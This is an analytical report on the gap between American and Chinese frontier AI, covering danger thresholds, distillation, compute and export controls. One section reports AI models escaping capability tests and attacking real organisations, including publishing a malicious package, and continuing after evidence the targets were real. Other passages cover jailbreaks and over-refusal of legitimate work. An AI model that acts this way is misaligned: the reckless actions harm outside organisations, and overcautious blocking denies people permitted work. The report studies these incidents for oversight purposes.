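Anthropic has a higher threshold, CB-2, for new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In April its test was whether a model could significantly help attackers such as a moderately funded team with expert members, and the company judged that Mythos Preview could not. Experts found the model very good at combining published research but poor at separating feasible plans from infeasible ones. In one trial, people with biology PhDs used the model to work on catastrophic scenarios, and every plan they produced had critical flaws.

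As of June, Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Read literally, April's definition of CB-2 seems to cover such a model. But Anthropic had already conceded in April that many models gave "significant help" in the literal sense, and that it would probably revise the wording. By September it described CB-2 as the point where a model could functionally replace rare experts, and it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short.

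The narrower definition may well be better, because a threshold that many ordinary models pass is useless as a warning. But the date on which a company crosses its own threshold then depends partly on how the company words it. MCNAIR's independent review of the September decision notes that Anthropic depends on tests run by people. Such tests are slow and expensive, so they are hard for anyone to repeat on a rival's model.

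Even with help from a model that scores highly on these tests, an attacker still needs hands-on laboratory skill, materials and a way to avoid detection. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how much these obstacles reduce the danger. The company also compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2023. This is a reasonable way to track how much AI has added to the risk since then, but it can't measure how much one company would reduce the risk by withholding a model if its rivals' models already give similar help.

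#### Chinese and open-weight models

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, the open-weight model it released on 16 June 2026, so it had set no danger threshold for the model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, an outside evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks.

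Both of those American models date from April 2026. If GLM-5.2 was a few months behind them in biology, it was probably more capable than Claude Opus 4, which was almost 13 months old when GLM-5.2 was released. In that case, anyone could download a model with the level of ability that first led Anthropic to take precautions within 13 months of Claude Opus 4's release, and perhaps sooner, since an earlier open-weight model might have reached that level.

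The American government's figures fit this estimate but don't confirm it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the model 74.5 percent on FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems, compared with 79.0 for GPT-5.5 and 83.0 for Mythos Preview. The benchmark's physics and chemistry olympiad questions are a poor guide to how well a model could help with a weapon. CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

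### Automated AI research

AI that greatly speeds up AI research could widen a small lead, but the public record on it is thinner than for biology.

The companies' thresholds for AI research also differ. Anthropic's is AI that compresses two years of progress into one. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework set its "High" level at a model that helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would. A company could pass OpenAI's level long before Anthropic's, so if the two companies reported reaching their thresholds on the same date, that would not show that their models were equally capable.

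In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend, which Anthropic attributed to causes other than AI's help with research. The model had also saturated many of the company's most objective tests, so Anthropic had to rely on trends, which are noisy and describe the past, and on reports from its own staff, which are subjective. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was on the expected trend and well below the level of its human engineers. It reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September.

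No developer reports crossing a threshold in these statements, so there is no date from which to measure a rival's lag. Outsiders have disputed the statements, however. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the relevant part of Anthropic's February risk report with access to unpublished material. In May it wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. This criticism of the company's argument doesn't imply that METR thought the risk was high. METR's own testing of Mythos 5 was consistent with Anthropic's view of that model.

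The dispute was still going on in November. Four days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at the company (linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) discusses Anthropic's treatment of this threshold under a heading that begins "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

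METR's work at Anthropic can't show whether OpenAI, Google or a Chinese company gets the same benefit from its own models. A rival can't simply get that benefit by paying to use Anthropic's Fable 5, because the model's filters cover requests to help develop frontier models, as well as requests about biology and hacking.

### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests. Over the next two months, four developers reported that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests run by Irregular, a security-testing company.

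| Developer | What happened | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four Claude models entered outside organisations' systems | 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | A model broke into a real website that it had mistaken for a fictional target | 4 August |
| Meta | Muse Spark exploited a security flaw at another company | 5 August |
| Google | Gemini entered the systems of three companies | 18 September |

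The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In the Anthropic and OpenAI tests, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes most of the methods as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords. In the most elaborate case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed the package before the repository removed it about an hour later.

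#### One tester's mistake

These four cases are not independent evidence about AI models. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. An Irregular spokesperson attributed Google's incident to the same issue that had affected the other developers, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic each described a test in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website, so the two companies may have run the same exercise.

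The developers share some of the blame. Anthropic's instructions didn't specify which systems the model could attack, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection for months. The security specialist Katie Moussouris was "taken aback by how long it took them" and surprised that the companies had not monitored their models in real time (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

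#### What the models did with the open connection

The models reached the internet through a misconfigured connection, but that doesn't explain why some of them kept attacking after finding signs that the targets were real. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. On 9 September, after a closer study, it withdrew much of that explanation because it had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation.

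To test that reasoning, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to conclude that the internet was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly.

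The other Claude models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic took this as an encouraging sign in July, but the model usually continued the attack when researchers reran the episode, so the original result may have been luck.

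That finding is a reason for caution about Google's account. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases when it determined that the companies were real. Even if this is true, it may be a poor guide to what Gemini would usually do, and Google has not published a comparable study. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) reports that Google had known about the break-ins since July but disclosed them only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google had thought disclosure unnecessary because its model had caused no harm and had stopped each time.

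#### Evidence from other testers

Two incidents did not involve Irregular, so they are better evidence about the models. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agent found its own way onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw, not through a connection left open by mistake (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026).

The other was a test by AISI in late July, in which the institute deliberately allowed internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI made 122 attempts with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI's finding that 17 of the actions came from Mythos 5. The other two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining five models had none. AISI had not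 told the models exactly how they could use the internet, which probably contributed to the unsanctioned actions, but all seven had the same instructions.

The tendency therefore exists in models from at least two developers, but it varies widely between models and seems to respond to training. In Anthropic's recreation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI reported a similar improvement, according to R&D World. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked decoy targets in 56 percent of samples in a simulated test, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, avoided them. Both companies were testing their own models, and the newer Claude models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Those models might behave better or worse on the real internet.

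The break-ins also show that a harmful attack can require little hacking skill. Muse Spark broke into a real company even though it had scored zero on Irregular's test of long attacks.

### Do safeguards spread as fast as abilities?

Anthropic and OpenAI tied stronger safeguards to their biology warnings in 2025, eight weeks apart. AISI helped test these safeguards. According to OpenAI, AISI began looking for weaknesses in the company's defences against biological misuse in May 2025, including those of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

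The companies have kept adjusting these safeguards, sometimes loosening them. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters to block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, because they had been stopping too much legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company still barred work such as virology and toxicology, which could serve either medicine or weapons. Organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 without its strongest filters, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

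Safeguards on Chinese models are well behind the models' abilities. CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. GLM-5.2 refused more of these questions than other Chinese models did, so safeguards have improved somewhat.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that CAISI gave it with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of 10 tasks that involved writing working attacks without a stated malicious purpose. This difference probably explains why it also refused none of the practical tasks SaferAI set it in hacking and biology. Kimi K3.1 Pro likewise refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

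American companies' safeguards are uneven too. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. According to The Next Web, Far.ai, another nonprofit, discovered hundreds of them that worked on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. But both models are closed, so their developers can block a jailbreak once they learn of it. Separate filters can also help. Anthropic found that Fable 5's would have blocked the three break-ins it studied in depth, all of which took place with such filters switched off.

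Refusals can hinder defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend against the break-in by OpenAI's models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that works once can stop millions of further attacks. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue has a point about hacking when organisations can act quickly, as Hugging Face did, but his argument is much weaker for biology, where a defence may require a new vaccine.

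Better training by Chinese developers would narrow the gap in refusals, but only for people who use the models as supplied. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so CAISI warns that its refusal tests show only the minimum help a determined user could get.

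## How a capability passes from one developer to another

Chinese developers have matched American capabilities much faster than they have matched American safeguards. Whether anyone can slow a capability's spread depends on how it spreads. A government can restrict chips and a company can block suspicious accounts, but neither can stop two research teams from independently having the same idea.

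Most followers have far less compute than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) considers whether a company with much less compute can keep up by inventing better methods faster, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both learn to train twice as efficiently, the leader still has the same tenfold advantage in compute. Epoch AI concludes that only training on a rival's outputs clearly helps the follower more, and that even this probably can't close the whole gap.

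### Independent discovery

Some rivals catch up too quickly to have copied anything, as OpenAI did with Anthropic's new models in April and November 2026. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months. So a company that learned a rival's whole method on the day of release would still need that long to train a new model, though it could adjust an existing one faster. A lag of a few weeks is therefore good evidence that both companies were already working on the same capability.

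AI developers get similar results partly because they start from similar materials. They train on much the same public text and code, read the same papers and can buy the same training tasks. An important type is the reinforcement learning environment, in which a model learns by trial and error on a practice task, such as repairing a broken program. According to *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments and data, and followers, many of them Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount.

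A follower can gain a skill this way without using the leader's model, so blocking the follower's accounts would not help. Lambert thinks people who focus on distillation overlook this. He expects followers to struggle more as the frontier moves from programming, where public code is plentiful, into fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the data is private. By the same reasoning, hacking skill should spread faster than skill in laboratory biology, because software and records of its past flaws are public, while much laboratory know-how is not written down.

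A follower might also invent better methods than the leaders use. A shortage of compute makes efficiency urgent, and a risky experiment that fails wastes less on a small training run than on a huge one. DeepSeek, for example, devised a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute.

But Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably have the advantage here too. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Some inventions also save more compute on larger training runs. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern language models and reasoning models. The leaders also pay better. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

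### Papers, hints and people

Copying a method is cheaper than inventing it, because the copier doesn't have to run the failed experiments. Published research is the easiest source, but the leaders read it too. DeepSeek's papers help OpenAI as well as Z.ai, so they do little to close the gap between those two.

A company that publishes nothing still shows its rivals what is possible when it releases a product. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics who knew only the outline of its design built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half as much training compute.

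Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model about five months after OpenAI did, so if that is true, reproducing a method can take much less time than turning it into a product.

Researchers who change employers take what they know with them. Some have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral in France, but others move to the companies with the most money and compute. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff movement therefore probably helps American companies keep up with one another more than it helps Chinese companies, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

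Developers behind the leaders still have to do a lot of their own research. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They would not need to do this if they could follow another developer's training recipe.

### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In the original technique, the weaker model also learned from the probability the stronger one assigned to every possible next word. A rival who uses a public service usually gets only the finished text, which contains less information but is still useful.

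DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, using about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI reports the results on three tests: AIME (a difficult mathematics competition for school students), MATH (an easier collection of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
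| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest of the Qwen models is about a twentieth of its size.

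All the scores fall as the models get smaller, but some fall much faster than others. The 7-billion-parameter model keeps 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only about 70 percent on AIME and GPQA, so a developer that tested only on MATH would overestimate how closely it matched R1. The smallest model gets 33.8 percent on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25 percent. A small model can learn to solve familiar kinds of problem almost as well as its teacher, but it loses much more on problems that need wide knowledge or long reasoning.

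The table doesn't include the Qwen models' scores before distillation, so it doesn't show how much distillation improved them. Epoch AI estimates that without distillation, a model would have needed several times as much initial training compute to get the same GPQA scores, and at least a hundred times as much to get the same MATH scores. It thinks distillation reduces the initial training compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, but the evidence for that is thin. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, though distillation was only one part of its training.

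Moonshot and Z.ai train large models, which should lose less capability in distillation than these small ones did, but the two companies face other limits. To reason well in many different settings, a model needs to practise by trial and error, which requires its own compute and training environments. A distilled model may also do better on benchmarks than in general use. Finally, a developer can only distil a model it can access.

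"The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). That would be right if Chinese companies only distilled other companies' models. But a company that saves money by distilling can spend more on its own research, which could put it ahead.

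#### The accusations against Chinese companies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train on Claude's answers. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. All three wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, programming or using software tools. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

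Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses and other data about the requests. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They called distillation the core of the six companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

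China's foreign ministry said that the accusations were unfounded and that the country's progress came from its own work. ABC News reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless but also defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry threatened to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese companies over distillation. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate but objects that these companies used fake accounts and broke its terms of service.

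There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models, but much weaker evidence that their progress depends mainly on distillation. If each exchange used 10,000 tokens, a figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert, MiniMax got about 130 billion tokens from Claude. Lambert thinks 100 billion would be enough to improve a model meaningfully. On the same assumption, DeepSeek got about 1.5 billion, less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models, though it may have taken more from other American companies.

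Some of the agencies' details are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out only 37 days after Fable 5. Moonshot could have used the data in the last stages of training, but most of Kimi K3's abilities must have come from earlier work.

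Anthropic also cites distillation as an argument for export controls. It says much of the quick progress of Chinese companies comes from American models, so people are wrong to take that progress as proof that the controls have failed. This may be partly true, but Anthropic has long supported the controls and competes with the companies it accuses.

#### Can developers stop it?

The security agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm an ordinary customer whom the company suspects by mistake. A harder problem, as Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, is that even if a company stops a rival from querying its model directly, the rival can buy records of other people's conversations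 with it.

### Theft

Anyone who stole a closed model's weights would get even the abilities that the developer's filters hide from the public. A rival that distills the model gets only a sample of its answers. Anthropic's accusations in February were about distillation, not stolen weights.

Spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building an atomic bomb. Stealing a model's weights could close a gap of several months within days, but the thief would start to fall behind again unless it also stole the next version. Stolen training methods would stay useful for longer, though the thief would need the compute to apply them.

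In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put certain model weights under export control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Removing the licence requirement makes little difference to theft, because thieves would have ignored it.

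### Falling costs

Training a model to a given level takes less compute as methods improve, so a follower can reach last year's frontier with less than the leader used. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 operations and roughly guesses that OpenAI's o1, which scored slightly higher, took ten times as many. The American security agencies call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of getting data by distillation.

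A simple formula shows how falling costs, growing compute and distillation together affect the lag:

lag in years = log(*R*/*d*) / log(*G*)

- *R* is the leader's compute divided by the follower's.
- *d* is how many times less compute the follower needs because of distillation.
- *G* is how many times a developer's effective compute grows each year, counting both new chips and better methods.

Suppose every developer's compute triples each year, and better methods each year cut the compute needed for any given level of capability to a third. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year (*G* = 9). A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no distillation is 12.6 months behind, the time its effective compute takes to grow tenfold. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs to a third, its effective compute only has to grow 3.3-fold, which takes 6.6 months.

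These numbers are only an illustration, so it means little that the second answer is close to the measured Chinese lag of seven months. They are plausible, though. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The formula shows why a company with a tenth of the compute may be only months behind. It also shows that the lag is sensitive to the compute gap. With these growth rates, the lag would rise by six months each time the gap tripled.

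#### Frontier performance on a home computer

Running a model takes much less compute than training one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. If that still holds, someone with a good gaming computer can now run a model that does about as well on general tests as GPT-5.2 Pro, the best model of December 2025.

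In the R1 table, small models do best on familiar kinds of test, so they may be further behind than this result suggests in work that needs wide knowledge. But if a model that fits on one graphics card becomes good enough to break into a hospital's network, limits on shipments to large data centres will not keep it from criminals.

### How much compute each side has

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip that began shipping in 2022, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of the compute that five American developers were using in December 2025:

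| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million. OpenAI's compute had grown about 17-fold in two years. The company used roughly half of it for research and training and half for serving customers.

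Epoch AI has not yet published comparable estimates for individual Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total for all Chinese companies and all uses at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chips rented in other countries make up just over 1 million of this, Chinese-made chips 0.9 million, and legal imports and smuggled chips about 0.45 million each. A second estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models seem to need, is nearly the same.

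ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such a long distance. A reader objected that this delay should not matter much for training, which seems right because the chips that have to exchange data quickly are all in the same data centre.

More compute does not guarantee a better model. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) each had hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, but their models still fell behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.

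The gap in AI compute between the United States and China will probably grow for the next few years. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 23 million. Huawei's main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

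Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that this will rise to 141,000 by early 2028. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, already has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. For several years, Nvidia responded to each new limit by designing a chip that fell just below it. The first two were the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good as the chips they replaced, according to ChinaTalk. American officials banned these two chips a year later, and Nvidia then sold China the H20, which was much weaker for training but very good for running models.

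The US government has since loosened some controls and tightened others. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company can send China at most half as many units of a product as it sells for use in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. American licensing decisions could therefore change the compute gap more than anything Huawei is likely to do in that time.

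On 19 November 2026 the bureau extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide significant compute, with a threshold equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. Rented chips made up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total, so the rule could have a large effect if the government enforces it.

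Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of the compute in the country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) reported that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so if the smuggled chips provide about as much compute per watt as OpenAI's, they amount to roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is within Epoch's range but about twice its median.

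Trade records provide part of the evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries often count trade differently, and not every server contains AI chips, so the mismatch can't give an exact number. Nanos and colleagues argue that the servers' high average price means many of them contain AI chips.

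The November rule already seems to be having some effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres there with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But they point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

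### What could lengthen the lag

A wider compute gap is the most direct cause of a longer lag. Epoch AI thinks, without much confidence, that Chinese models have stayed about the same distance behind American ones because the compute gap has not changed much. It doubts that Chinese companies will catch up much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

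Leaders could also withhold their best models from the public. Outsiders could not query Claude Mythos Preview, so a company that depended on distillation had nothing to copy until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, two months later. OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview anyway. Withholding a model should therefore slow followers that depend on copying more than rivals that have the compute to develop the capability themselves.

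The most uncertain factor is how much AI speeds up AI research. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

Even a large speed-up might not lengthen the lag, since a follower seven months behind would get the same help from its own model seven months later. The lag grows if the leader gets more out of an equally good model, for example by running ten times as many copies. It shrinks if the follower can use the leader's model for its own research. According to the American security agencies, MiniMax did this by using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to develop its software.

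The table shows what future measurements should look like if each of these causes is strong.

| Cause | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Rivals with plenty of compute match a new ability within weeks, even if the leader kept its model private |
| Shared papers and training environments | Lags stay short in programming and hacking but are longer in fields with private data |
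| Distillation | Followers remain weak at whatever the leaders' filters block, and fall back when leaders withhold models or close accounts |
| Falling costs | Small models keep reaching old frontier levels on schedule, even when leaders withhold their newest models |
| A wider compute gap | Chinese lags grow in every skill, while the best-supplied American companies stay close together |
| Models withheld from outsiders | Lags between public releases stay short, but testers with access to private models find longer ones |
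| Leaders' use of AI in research | Lags grow even where the compute gap stays the same, and grow most behind companies that run the most AI researchers |

Researchers may be able to use the rule on rented chips to test whether a shortage of chips slows Chinese developers. Existing data centres have until February 2027 to comply, and a training run takes about three months, so any effect on Chinese models will probably not appear before the middle of 2027. American companies are also trying to block distillation, which could lengthen the lag too. Researchers could distinguish the two effects by which skills fall behind. A shortage of chips should slow progress in everything, while a loss of access to American models should most affect the skills that Chinese companies had been copying, such as programming and the use of software tools.

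Anthropic has predicted that American models will be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if the government tightens chip controls and stops distillation. If the government does both and the lag in 2028 is still around seven months, Chinese developers must have depended less on American chips and models than Anthropic believes, or have found ways around the rules.

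## What companies and governments did under competition

How fast a capability spreads depends partly on chips, copying, and what developers do when a rival is close. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a close rival gives up precautions to stay ahead. If AI companies behave this way, we would expect them to weaken their safety rules as competitors get closer and to avoid any pause that a competitor won't match.

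Evidence that a company is racing has to connect a decision to something a rival did or was expected to do. The company might give that as its reason, or the timing might be hard to explain in any other way. Speed alone isn't enough, because a company might shorten its tests just as much without a close rival if customers were waiting or it was about to go public.

### What safety frameworks allow if a rival is less careful

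#### Anthropic

Anthropic's framework has changed the most. Until February 2026, the company promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in the third version of its policy, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) calls the most significant update so far. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company declines to commit to taking the industry-wide measures alone.

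Anthropic's stated reason is that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company gave Business Insider a shorter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

This is the clearest case of a company loosening a safety rule because of its rivals. But Anthropic was acting in anticipation, since it wrote that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". The new policy also leaves the company freer to release products, a freedom it would have welcomed even without competitors.

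An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
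| One competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards, the situation that most worries people who make the catch-up argument. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

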